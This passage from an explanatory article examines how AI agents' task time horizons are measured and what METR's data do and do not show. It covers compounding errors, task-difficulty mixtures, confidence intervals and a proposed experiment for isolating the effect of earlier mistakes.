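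A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, where p was 0.999 for half the tasks and 0.961 for the rest, 46% of runs fail in the first 50 steps, but only 15% of the remaining runs fail in the next 50. The failure rate seems to fall because most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, although it never changes on any single task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that METR's curves, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

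If the failure rate is constant over the course of a task, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on one run of a two-hour task. For the frontier models in METR's newer data, Zhao finds that succeeding on both runs is typically as likely as succeeding once on a task only about 1.4 times as long, which would mean that risk grows faster than task length.

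But this result depends on which tasks Zhao includes. With only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the evidence for a rising failure rate was not statistically clear for any of the ten frontier models. The method also relies on the start of a long task being no harder than a short task, but in Zhao's experiment it was harder.

Horizons have grown quickly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Under Ord's constant rate, an increase from one hour to 12 means that the chance of getting through each minute of human work rose from 98.9% to 99.9%. Predictions for more reliable work depend heavily on the curve:

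| For a 50% horizon of 12 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and Ord considers them deeply uncertain. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error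 in the human completion times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Long runs and hard tasks

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds but took 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed ones. Compounding errors could cause this, but so could harder tasks. On issues that a developer would need at least an hour to fix, all three systems succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time.

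Long runs can fail more often than short ones even if errors don't compound. Suppose an agent takes 15 steps on each easy task and solves 90% of them, but takes 50 steps on each hard task and solves 20%. Its long runs fail eight times as often as its short ones, even if each failure comes from a single idea that the agent lacks. Failure can also lengthen a run if the agent keeps searching or enters a loop.

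METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every run, all six results would match on only about 3% of tasks.

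The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of how hard the task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose steadily outside that range. If each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, the 30-minute tasks would have been considerably harder than the two-minute ones.

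To isolate compounding, researchers need to keep the task the same and change only the earlier errors, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running totals. For code search, they could stop an agent partway through a run and let it continue once from each of two versions of its notes, one with a correct reading of a file and one with a mistake. The difference in success rates would measure the harm from the mistake, and the share of runs that recover would show how often later evidence corrects it.
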